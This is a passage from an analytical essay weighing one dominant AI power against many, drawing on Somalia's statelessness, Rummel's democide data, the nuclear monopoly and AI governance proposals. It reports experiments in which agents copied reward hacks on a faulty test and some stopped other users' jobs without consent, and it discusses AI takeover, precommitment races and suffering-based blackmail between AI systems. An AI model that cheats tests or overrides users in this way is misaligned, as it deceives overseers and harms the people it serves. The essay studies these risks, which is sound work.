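Fourteen of the eighteen indicators improved and two got worse. Leeson marks income as unclear because managers under Barre exaggerated their output, and much of what the country produced was military equipment. Some of the data are poor. The figure of 0.3% for babies with low birth weight is almost certainly wrong, since the rate is far higher even in rich countries.

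Foreign aid makes the comparison harder to interpret. It fell from 58% of national income in the mid-1980s to 9% later. Aid had paid for nearly all schooling, so the drop could explain why literacy and enrolment fell. But money from Somalis abroad and UN relief in the 1990s could explain some of the gains. Leeson replies that remittances grew partly because the government could no longer obstruct them, and that the UN's arrival also provoked fighting.

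Somalia might also have improved anyway, as many poor countries did. It did well compared with Djibouti and Kenya, where life expectancy fell by about 15%. *Somalia after state collapse*, by Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, also found that its economy improved relative to those of other African countries. Ethiopia is a more revealing comparison, because it too lost a brutal dictator in 1991 but got a new government. Infant mortality fell by 28.5% in Ethiopia, compared with 24.4% in Somalia, and life expectancy rose by 9%, compared with 5.4% in Somalia.

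These figures give a rough break-even probability for accepting a ruler. Suppose that Somalis in 1991 could either stay stateless or accept a new ruler, who would either do as well as Ethiopia's government or change nothing. Judged by infant mortality, they should have accepted only if the chance of the better ruler was above 24.4/28.5, or about 86%. Judged by life expectancy, the threshold is 5.4/9, or 60%. Ethiopia's progress had many causes, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that having no ruler can be much better than having a bad one and not much worse than having a mediocre one.

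However, the comparison leaves out the first two years. In the year after the collapse, civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people. If 350,000 babies were born each year, the fall in infant mortality saved about 13,000 lives a year, and it would take 23 years to save as many lives as were lost in that one year. The data also end in 2005, just before a new war between a foreign-backed government and the Islamic courts that had taken over Mogadishu. And the figures include two northern regions that had weak governments of their own.

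Leeson argues in *Anarchy Unbound* that a country like Somalia can't expect to get good government, not that anarchy would be better than good government. The economist Dani Rodrik replied that Leeson was making the opposite mistake to utopianism, because a better state may be achievable even if a perfect one isn't. He also argued that people can enforce agreements without a state only in groups small enough for them to see who cheats. Leeson answered that traders in precolonial Africa had dealt with strangers by adopting burdensome customs that a cheat wouldn't bother with.

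Another economist, Randall Holcombe, doubted that anarchy would last. Like Nozick, he expected protection rackets to grow into governments, and he feared that these governments might be more oppressive than today's.

Olson thought that a better outcome, democracy, emerges when several groups have fought and none can overpower the rest. In England in 1689, no faction was strong enough to install its own autocrat, so the factions settled for a parliament that included them all, with independent courts to protect each from the others. He added that the groups must live mixed together, or each leader will become the autocrat of a smaller territory. Rival AI companies in one country meet that condition much better than the United States and China do.

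### Counting the victims of governments

Other governments have killed far more people than Somalia's former regime did. The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for murder by governments, which excludes deaths in combat. He first estimated the twentieth-century total at 174 million and later raised it to 262 million, about six times the number of people who died in combat. He concluded that "power kills, absolute power kills absolutely". He attributed 151 million deaths to the fifteen deadliest regimes up to 1987, about 128 million of them to a handful of communist states and Nazi Germany.

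The rise from 174 to 262 million shows how much the total depends on what we count as murder. Rummel added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine, which he had previously left out entirely, and 50 million under colonial rule. His definition covers deaths that a government causes intentionally or through reckless indifference. That is a reasonable moral standard, but applying it requires judging what rulers knew and whether they cared. Someone who attributes most of the famine deaths to ignorance will get a much lower total.

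Rummel's sources are another problem. He collected estimates from other people's books, and admitted that his Mexican figures were little more than informed guesses. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked the figures for Tito's Yugoslavia that Rummel had compiled this way in *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*. Dulić found that they rested largely on hearsay and claims by highly biased authors, and that these claims had influenced the middle estimates Rummel used in his statistical work.

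Even if we halve Rummel's total, governments still murdered about three times as many people as died in combat. But many governments did their worst killing during wars, as the Nazis did, so government murder and war aren't really alternatives. We also can't infer from either number what would have happened without governments, since hardly anyone in the twentieth century lived without one.

The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years, or more than 6% a year. If Somalia had about 7 million people in 1991, the war and drought killed about 4% of them in a year. Anarchy at its worst was not much less deadly than one of the worst tyrannies, but the killing in Somalia died down by itself, whereas the Khmer Rouge stayed in power until Vietnam invaded.

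Rummel's figures are much better evidence against unchecked power than against government in general, because constrained governments committed few of the murders he counted, as Locke would have expected.

### One superpower

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro disputed the idea that a dominant state would at least keep the peace among foreigners, even if it treated them no better than a tyrant treats subjects. He calculated that great powers spent 18% of their years at war when there were several of them and 16% during the Cold War. The United States was the only great power left after the Cold War, and it spent 13 of the next 22 years at war, or 59%.

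Monteiro blamed the position of lone superpower more than the country that held it. Weak states that defy the superpower can't turn to another great power for protection, so they arm themselves, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The superpower then has good reason to stop them and little to fear from trying. If it withdraws instead, weak states are freer to fight one another.

The percentages exaggerate the difference because they are averages for each great power, and in a world with five great powers, any of the five could be at war. If each were independently at war 18% of the time, at least one would be at war in 63% of years, slightly more than under a single superpower. Their wars aren't independent, however, because great powers often fight each other. Those wars are also the deadliest, and they cannot happen in a world with one great power. Monteiro's period also includes only four American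 wars, two of which followed the attacks of September 2001.

His argument is still useful because the United States was far ahead of other countries but could not make them obey. An AI leader might spend years in that position before it became dominant, if it ever did. Meanwhile, its rivals would have reason to look for a desperate means of defence, and the leader would have reason to strike before they found one.

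### Four years with the only bomb

The closest precedent for a decisive lead in AI is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. In 1946, the United States offered to end it through the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The Americans would have given up their bombs once these controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk, and the plan was never adopted.

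In the years after the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its advantage to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, and threaten war if it refused. He thought the threat would probably be enough. Russell later became a famous campaigner for nuclear disarmament and for a time denied having held this view. In a 1959 BBC interview, he admitted that he had held it and said that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out.

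He had a serious argument. In 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people. A 1% chance of a later nuclear war that kills 300 million is worse, with an expected loss of 3 million. But the committee also concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or loosen its leaders' hold on the country, so the United States would have killed millions of people and still had an enemy capable of building a bomb.

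This was one of several reasons the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union. It had only about 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. It had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. Few Americans wanted another war, and many would have thought an unprovoked attack monstrous.

The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. In 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953. But the Soviet government knew that a bomb was possible, gave its own project enormous resources and had spies inside the American one, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Its first bomb was largely a copy of an American design. The United States had about 170 bombs by then, and its advantage in numbers was growing quickly.

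In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the four-year lag was too short because the attack time was longer. The United States would have had to build hundreds of bombs and then raise an army to occupy the largest country in the world.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Olson's reason for restraint may disappear if AI can do people's work. Suppose a ruler takes a third of all income, and a year of schooling costs the ruler one dollar and raises national income by six dollars. The ruler collects two dollars in return, so the schooling is worth funding. If AI makes extra human work worth so little that the same schooling adds only 60 cents, the ruler collects 20 cents, and one who cared only about revenue would close the school.

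The coltan boom hints at what this might look like. Sánchez de la Sierra found that armed groups dismantled the courts and tax offices they had been running in the villages when they could collect plenty of money by stopping porters on the road from the mine. Unlike a ruler with robots, these groups still needed miners.

Olson also noted that hunter-gatherers seldom kept slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough to be worth guarding. This supports part of Herd's case that an all-powerful ruler would have no use for cruelty. But hunter-gatherers who were no use to their neighbours could usually live somewhere else, which the subjects of a global ruler couldn't do.

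No past power has been both global and secure. Even the worst tyrannies in Rummel's data had borders, and foreigners could shelter their refugees or invade. For example, 400,000 Somalis who had taken refuge in Ethiopia came home in the year that Barre fell. If one ruler had controlled the whole world, they would have had no other country to flee to.

Anarchy has also always been local. Somalis without a state bought imported telephones, vaccinated their children with help from UN agencies and lived on money from relatives in countries with working governments. Their experience shows that people can organise a good deal for themselves when a predatory state disappears, but it tells us much less about a world in which nobody anywhere can restrain the makers of powerful AI.

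The nuclear monopoly may also be a misleading guide to AI, because a bomb can destroy a city but can't govern it or design a better bomb. The United States would have needed millions of willing soldiers to turn its lead into control. An advanced AI might do the work of those soldiers and of administrators, speed up the development of its own successor, and catch spies. But AI is spreading much faster than the bomb did, and today's leaders are months ahead rather than years.

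American leaders had practical as well as moral reasons not to attack in 1945–49. This single case can't show whether the moral reasons would have been enough on their own, so it doesn't establish that a decent country can be trusted with a decisive advantage.

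## Whether humans fare better with one powerful AI system or many

An AI system that has its own goals and does not need people might have none of the reasons for restraint that American leaders had in 1945–49. If such systems come to hold most of the power, human welfare will depend on their goals, and may also depend greatly on whether there is one such system or many.

### A tenth of the chances or a tenth of the advocates

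Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether people would be safer if one AI system defeated all the others or if many survived. Suppose that each new power-seeking AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's interests. If one system defeats the rest, humanity has about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. They tentatively prefer the second outcome. They add that people might have some influence even if few systems are aligned, as small states do when they join coalitions.

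However, a 10% chance of everything with one system gives humanity the same share of the future on average as a near-certain tenth with many. If people valued a tenth of the world's resources only a tenth as much as all of them, the two outcomes would be equally good, and any risk of war would make many systems the worse choice.

A secure tenth of the resources that superintelligent systems could command is probably worth much more to humanity than a one-in-ten chance that a single system would provide all of them. Staying alive, healthy and free would take only a small part of those resources. If the whole is worth 100 to humanity, a secure tenth might be worth 80, while the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. This comparison assumes the tenth is secure, which depends on how many advocates people need, whether the systems fail independently and how often they fight.

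### How many advocates are enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of systems is aligned. The size of that critical mass can reverse their conclusion. The table gives the chance of reaching it if every system is equally powerful and has an independent 10% chance of being aligned:

| Share of systems that must be aligned | One system | 20 systems | 100 systems |
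|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 55% |
| 25% | 10% | 4% | about 0.001% |

In a large population of AI systems, the aligned share will be close to 10% and will hardly ever reach 25%. If people need only one system in twenty to advocate for them, a large population is therefore far safer than a single system. If they need one in four, they will almost certainly lose with a large population, whereas a single system might happen to be aligned.

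Which row applies depends on how hard it is to protect people. A few aligned systems might be enough if defence is easy, or if the other systems don't care what happens to humans. But if any hostile system could release a virus that kills everyone, every system would have to be aligned. If twenty systems each had a 90% chance of being aligned, all of them would be aligned only 12% of the time, so a single system with the same odds would be much safer.

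The table is also based on the assumption that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar methods and data, and copies of one model share all its flaws. This moves the odds with many systems closer to the odds with one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that 100 systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, and a 20% chance that they are independent. If people need 5% of the systems to be aligned, the chance of having that many falls from 98% to about 28%. If they need 25%, it rises from almost nothing to 8%.

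Copies of the same AI model can behave very much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Both setups used the same set of numbers overall, so the improvement came from mixing different numbers within each group. The experiment tested how agents divide up work, not their goals, but it suggests that copies of a model should not be counted as independent opinions.

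### Peace for how long?

People could also become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call civilian casualties of a conflict between AI systems, even if many of those systems were on their side. Suppose a secure tenth is worth 80, and there is a probability *w* of a war between the systems that kills everyone. Having many systems is then worth 80(1 − *w*), which is more than the 10 from a single system as long as *w* is below 87.5%.

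That margin shrinks over time because the risk of war adds up, whereas people gamble on a single system only once. With a 1% chance of war each year, the chance that peace has lasted falls below 12.5% after about 207 years. Two good centuries would have value, but someone who cares mostly about the distant future should prefer the single gamble unless the annual risk of war keeps falling. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the right answer about persistent conflict could overturn their preference.

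### The snipe and the clam

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that competition between AI systems is better for humanity whether the systems are hostile, kind or something in between.

A single hostile AI system can exterminate people at any time. If there are several hostile systems, one may protect people because a rival would gain more from their extinction. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb about a fisherman who profits when a snipe and a clam fight, and suggests that people could quietly recover their strength while the AI systems are busy with each other.

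Even kind systems might misunderstand what people want. An AI told to make people happy might drug them, like the citizens of *Brave New World*. Nobody could stop it if it were the only powerful system, but if there were many, the others could punish one that broke rules agreed in advance. If only some systems supported people, people could ally themselves with those and gradually defeat or reform the rest. Wu admits that this might end badly but thinks having a choice is better than having none.

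Much of this follows from Wu's definition of competition as a situation that stays stable for a long time and in which no AI can destroy or control another. That definition excludes the quick victory and the ruinous war that make people worry about competition. It also makes it hard to explain how rule-breakers would be punished. If no AI can destroy another, a rule-breaker has little to fear unless several others act together, and a coalition strong enough to eliminate an AI could also eliminate people.

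Unlike the fisherman in the proverb, who is stronger than the snipe and the clam and isn't standing between them, people would be weaker than the AI systems and would share land, power stations and air with them. Wu's suggestion about kind systems is more persuasive, because mistakes are easier to correct when somebody else has the power to object. But this safeguard works only if the other systems don't make the same mistake, and systems with similar training might all conclude that drugged people are happy.

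### Do AI systems check one another?

Several experiments published in October and November 2026 bear on the hope that many AI systems will restrain each other. They tested current models doing office and programming work, not superintelligences competing for control of the world.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid forbade code written just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

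This kind of copying could undo the benefit of independence. If twenty agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 77%. If all the others then see the cheat marked as accepted and 94% of them copy it, an average of about 72% of agents will cheat, rather than 7%.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

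Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Seeing a cheat also shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, so some of the copying may have come from learning a method rather than from becoming more willing to cheat. The habit didn't always last. A fresh agent given only the notes of a predecessor that had seen a cheat was hardly more likely to cheat than one whose predecessor had seen none.

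The models differed, which is the most encouraging result for people who favour many systems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. AI systems from several developers might therefore include some that resist a bad example, while copies of one system might all follow it.

Teams can also fail because everyone leaves the checking to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The agent and the team each had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, although no program could do both.

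The teams' programs missed more sick patients than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for two more. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and fix it, and these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

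Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The teams already had a manager to divide up the work. The best remedy was to have the manager also write a safety specification and to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. That programmer had authority only over safety, within a job that somebody else had set.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the results varied with the task. When the agents had to build a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and a lack of responsibility explained less of the difference between teams and single agents.

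The teams in both studies shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that worked for different people. Across 77 scenarios, they compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

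Larger teams often failed to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, on average. Opus 5 agents never did this. When agents arranged group meals and trips, at least one overrode another user's request in 65–77% of runs, depending on the model.

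Clear rules sometimes removed the problem. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, teams of Opus 5 agents booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases. When firmly instructed to book urgent patients the same day and act on what other callers told them, they did both in 95.3% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single shared agent. Separate agents can therefore do better than a single one if they have good rules and follow them.

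In each of these comparisons, the single agent was trying to do its job. They measure the performance lost by dividing work among several well-meaning agents, which is like comparing an uncoordinated world with a ruler already known to be good. They don't show how people would fare if the single agent were hostile, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want more than one. The teams also had little reason to expose each other's misconduct, whereas rivals might gain from doing so.

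### What competition selects for

Competition among AI systems could eliminate everything people care about, even if the systems never fight. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes minds that run on computers and replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules, until a thriving economy contains no one who is conscious. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because art, play and friendship use resources that their competitors devote to growth. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because the minds that devote the least to other things come to outnumber the rest. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, for example by taxing the fastest growers to support those who live worthwhile lives.

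Suppose half of the world's AI systems reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while the other half spend a tenth of their gains looking after people and grow by 9%. The second group's share falls from 50% to about 29% after a century and about 1% after five centuries.

How fast the caring systems' share shrinks depends on how much of their gains they spend on looking after people. If they spend only a thousandth, and AI systems grow 10% a year, their share takes about 50,000 years to fall to 1%. That leaves plenty of time to agree on rules, although much faster growth would shorten it. Caring would probably take a smaller fraction of the gains as the systems grew richer, since people's needs would not grow as fast as the economy.

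A system can also postpone spending on what it values. One that wanted human civilisation to flourish could reinvest everything for a thousand years before spending anything on that goal, so competition would favour patient systems rather than ones indifferent to people. But people alive during those thousand years would still need food, and if the competition never ends, the system may never judge it safe to start spending.

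Selection may favour cooperation too, because systems that keep their promises attract trading partners. If a good reputation adds two percentage points to a system's growth rate and caring for people subtracts one, systems that keep their promises and care for people will outgrow systems that do neither. But a system that deals honestly with other AI systems and ignores people would grow even faster. Cooperation protects people only if they are worth trading with, or if other systems treat kindness to people as a sign of honesty.

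In the example, the caring systems still grow by 9% a year even as their share falls, and the people they protect could become richer every century. Those people would be in danger only if the faster-growing systems could rob them or outbid them for scarce resources such as land and energy.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that contest even if no AI ever tried to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, workers' pay has been around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer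 spending is around 70%.

AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers rely on AI sooner. At first, most people might grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and some people could go hungry even while the economy grows rapidly.

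Kulveit and colleagues see the same danger in culture. Destructive ideologies have usually been limited because they die out if they ruin the communities that believe in them. That limit would no longer apply to an ideology that AI systems passed on to each other, because it would not need human believers to survive.

When a healthy institution corrects a failing one, it can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost their job, citizens' income comes to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes and could neglect them, as Hadshar feared.

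Owning the AI might not help people who no longer understand what it does. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. But the monarchy's history is also a reason to doubt that people always lose power without noticing. Parliament fought one king and had him beheaded, and later drove out another. Owners who still controlled the courts, the money and the off switches might similarly fight to keep their power.

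*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, argues that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. The post also suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they arise, and offers a guess that these problems are ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe than misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power.

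This is a good answer to the idea that every transfer of decisions is dangerous, but a weaker answer to the problem of competition, because an AI that faithfully serves its company will help it replace workers and lobby against regulation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system can do what it was told while people as a whole lose control. Whether people could respond in time depends partly on the speed of change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios generally assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a revolt by voters could interrupt it.

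A single AI system could end the competition that pushes people aside, since it would have no rivals. But it wouldn't need people's work or taxes either. If it was aligned with humanity's interests, it could reserve land and energy for people and let them run their own affairs. If it wasn't, people would lose their influence at once instead of gradually. The argument for ending competition therefore supports a single system only if there is good reason to trust it, and it equally supports an agreement among many systems to compete less.

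### How bargaining fails

One of Kulveit's co-authors is unsure whether better-informed negotiators would reach such agreements more easily. In a LessWrong discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, the co-author says that even AI representatives perfectly loyal to their users may fail to solve collective problems, and that much depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. AI diplomats might settle an arms race, or they might start a "precommitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does.

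Suppose two equally strong systems dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth 40 to each. Any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

They may still fight if they misjudge their strength. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give 60 to both. They could correct the mistake by showing each other their weapons, but a weapon that depends on surprise is less effective once the enemy has seen it.

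Two AI systems may also fight if one is gaining power faster than the other. The slower system might accept an even split today but expect the other to demand 90 percent in ten years, when it will be strong enough to take it. If nobody can enforce a promise not to do so, the slower system has a reason to attack while it still can.

Precommitment causes a different problem. If one system irrevocably binds itself to take 70, its rival must either accept 30 or fight, which is worth 40. If the war would destroy 60 instead of 20, fighting is worth only 20 and the rival should give in. But the rival can use the same reasoning and bind itself first. If both bind themselves to demanding 70 before either learns what the other has done, they are committed to a war that neither wanted.

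AI systems might avoid some of these failures better than people do. If they could inspect each other's programs, they could check whether a promise was sincere, and they might build a machine to enforce it. But inspection could also speed up a precommitment race, because a threat works best when the other side can verify that it is real.

### Why indifferent systems might cause suffering

A war between AI systems could kill everyone, but threats between them could lead to something worse. A system that doesn't care about people has no reason of its own to torture them, but it might do so to gain leverage over a system that does care. For example, it could build many conscious minds and threaten to torment them unless its rival handed over half its resources. The aligned systems that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count as humanity's advocates would be the easiest to blackmail in this way.

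Suppose that carrying out the threat would leave the blackmailer 1 unit worse off and that a successful threat would leave it 100 units better off. If the target gives in with probability *y*, the blackmailer expects to gain from making the threat when 100*y* > 1 − *y*, or when *y* is above about 1%. A target known never to give in should therefore receive no threats of this kind. But the blackmailer might not believe this about the target, or might have committed itself to carrying out the threat before learning that the target would refuse. Refusing would then lead to the suffering it was meant to prevent.

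Tobias Baumann has suggested giving an AI a "surrogate goal", such as preventing the creation of some harmless object. The AI would care about this as much as about preventing suffering, so a blackmailer could threaten to make the object instead of threatening to cause suffering, with the same effect. If the blackmailer carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt. It is difficult to build an AI that responds to both threats alike, and to convince blackmailers that it does.

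A single system largely avoids this danger, because once it has taken control, nobody is left to blackmail it. It might still receive threats while it was taking power, or from factions within itself. Even without threats, it could cause extreme suffering if a sadist had shaped its aims or if it ran cruel experiments on conscious minds.

Even a small chance of such suffering can change which outcome is better. Suppose again that many systems are worth 80 to humanity and a single system of unknown aims is worth 10, and that extreme suffering is worth −10,000. If a single system would never cause such suffering, many systems become the worse choice once the chance that someone carries out such a threat exceeds about 0.7%. If a single system had the same 0.7% chance of causing it for its own reasons, many systems would still be better by about 70. The late-2026 experiments didn't test whether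 agents would threaten each other with suffering, so they help little in estimating either chance.

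## Coordination without a single ruler

If several powers followed common rules, they might avoid threatening one another without having to rely on a single ruler's good character. But someone has to deter violations, and an enforcer strong enough to make everyone comply would itself be a dominant actor. Any plan to coordinate AI without a ruler therefore has to explain who enforces the rules and what keeps the enforcer in check.

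### Kant's league of states

Immanuel Kant faced this problem in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law live in a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting. But he preferred a league of free states to a world state, because he thought laws lose their force as a government extends its reach. He expected a world monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" that crushed the beginnings of good and then collapsed into anarchy. The league's members would govern themselves, keep the peace with one another and gradually attract new members.

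Kant's league would have no police, so he relied on its members' interests to keep the peace. He wanted the members to be republics because people who have to fight and pay for a war are slow to vote for one. He also expected trade to give governments a reason to avoid war.

AI weakens these supports. Citizens have less reason to refuse a war if machines do the fighting, and a government that lives on revenue from AI may not need their consent. AI also removes Kant's reason for thinking that a despotic world state would collapse, since a ruler with loyal AI officials everywhere could enforce the law as strictly in the provinces as in the capital. This makes his warning against a world state more serious than it was in 1795, but it is also harder to believe, as he hoped, that a league could work without police.

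The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes a modern version of Kant's case in an essay against world government. It points out that central governments in federations such as the United States and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises. Even a world democracy with only a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year would have about a 63% chance of becoming one within a century. (The essay gives 37%, which is the chance that it would still be a democracy.)

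The essay recommends agreements among a few major powers, like the World Trade Organization and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Free riding is less of a problem in a small group because each member knows that the deal may collapse without it.

An agreement on frontier AI would need few members, since the United States and China do nearly all the largest training runs. But cheating on it could give a country power over everyone else, while cheating on the Montreal Protocol brought only cheaper refrigerators. The WTO enforces its rules by allowing a wronged member to raise tariffs on the offender, so it needs no force of its own and can't become a ruler. It is also weak. The United States disabled its appeals court in 2019 by refusing to approve new judges, and tariffs would be unlikely to deter a state that expected cheating to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

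### Powers that bind one another

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains anyone, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. Republics try to escape both by making powers restrain each other. As technology lets people quickly do terrible harm over longer distances, anarchy becomes intolerable across a wider area, and Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made it intolerable across the whole planet.

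His main example is the early United States. The states accepted a common government and gave up fighting one another, but they kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. A president who tried to conquer the states would have faced far more soldiers than he commanded. This arrangement lasted about seventy years, until the states fought a civil war over slavery. The central government grew much stronger afterwards.

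We can work out how strong an enforcer should be in a simple case. Suppose *n* powers, each with a strength of 1, set up an agency with a strength of *c*. The agency can discipline any one member by itself only if *c* is more than 1. But a member might capture the agency, and would then have a strength of 1 + *c* against *n* − 1 for all the others. They can still resist if

1 + *c* < *n* − 1, or *c* < *n* − 2.

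So *c* has to be more than 1 and less than *n* − 2, which is possible only with four or more powers. With five, an agency with a strength of 2 could discipline any member, and a member that captured it would have a combined strength of 3 against the other members' 4. With only two powers, an agency strong enough to discipline either would also make either one dominant if it captured the agency.

The United States and China lead frontier AI development. They could set up an agency that had inspectors but no military forces, and leave each country to respond if the inspectors caught the other cheating. This would avoid creating a new ruler, but it would work only as well as deterrence between the two countries.

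The calculation also assumes that the members are equally strong and that the others all resist together. If one member gained a decisive strategic advantage, no agency the rest could build would restrain it. Powers that want to bind each other therefore have to do so before any of them is far ahead, when each still hopes to win.

### One Western project or several

Merging projects within one alliance looks easier than binding rivals to an agreement. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines combining all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. China would still have its own projects, so the merged project would not be dominant at first, though it might soon become so.

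A merger should help most with racing, because companies that no longer compete have less reason to cut corners on safety. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than this suggests, because teams within the merged project might still compete, and regulators could slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and want to seem more responsible than those rivals.

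Merging Western AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling the chips of all Western companies might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for testing near the end. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

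The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined spies, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, those spies would have more staff and buildings to target. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep AI away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means to steal it and would have a stronger motive.

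The clearest effect of a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies sell their best systems because their rivals will if they don't, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose a hidden loyalty in its models, and the project would work so closely with the US government that neither would be much of a check on the other. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but Forethought asks what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring that policy.

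Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, though it thinks nobody should be confident either way. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and accepts that people who think the risk is higher might reasonably disagree. Its conclusion also depends on governments being able to regulate the race between separate companies. Two years later, Congress has still not passed a law to do this, which makes keeping the companies separate look worse than Forethought hoped.

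It also argues that the quality of an arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. Suppose a well-designed single project is worth 80 and a badly designed one 20, while several well-regulated projects are worth 75 and several badly regulated ones 35. If good and bad versions are equally likely, a single project is worth 50 on average and several are worth 55, so choosing several over one gains only 5. Raising the chance of a good version from 50% to 70% gains 12 with a single project and 8 with several.

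Some of the good versions combine central control with competing companies. A central project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, separate companies could do the training but need a central body's approval to build a much more capable model. Forethought also suggests making the leader sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit the lead to about a year if effective computing power grew tenfold every year, or to three months if it grew tenfold every three months.

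### The One Ring

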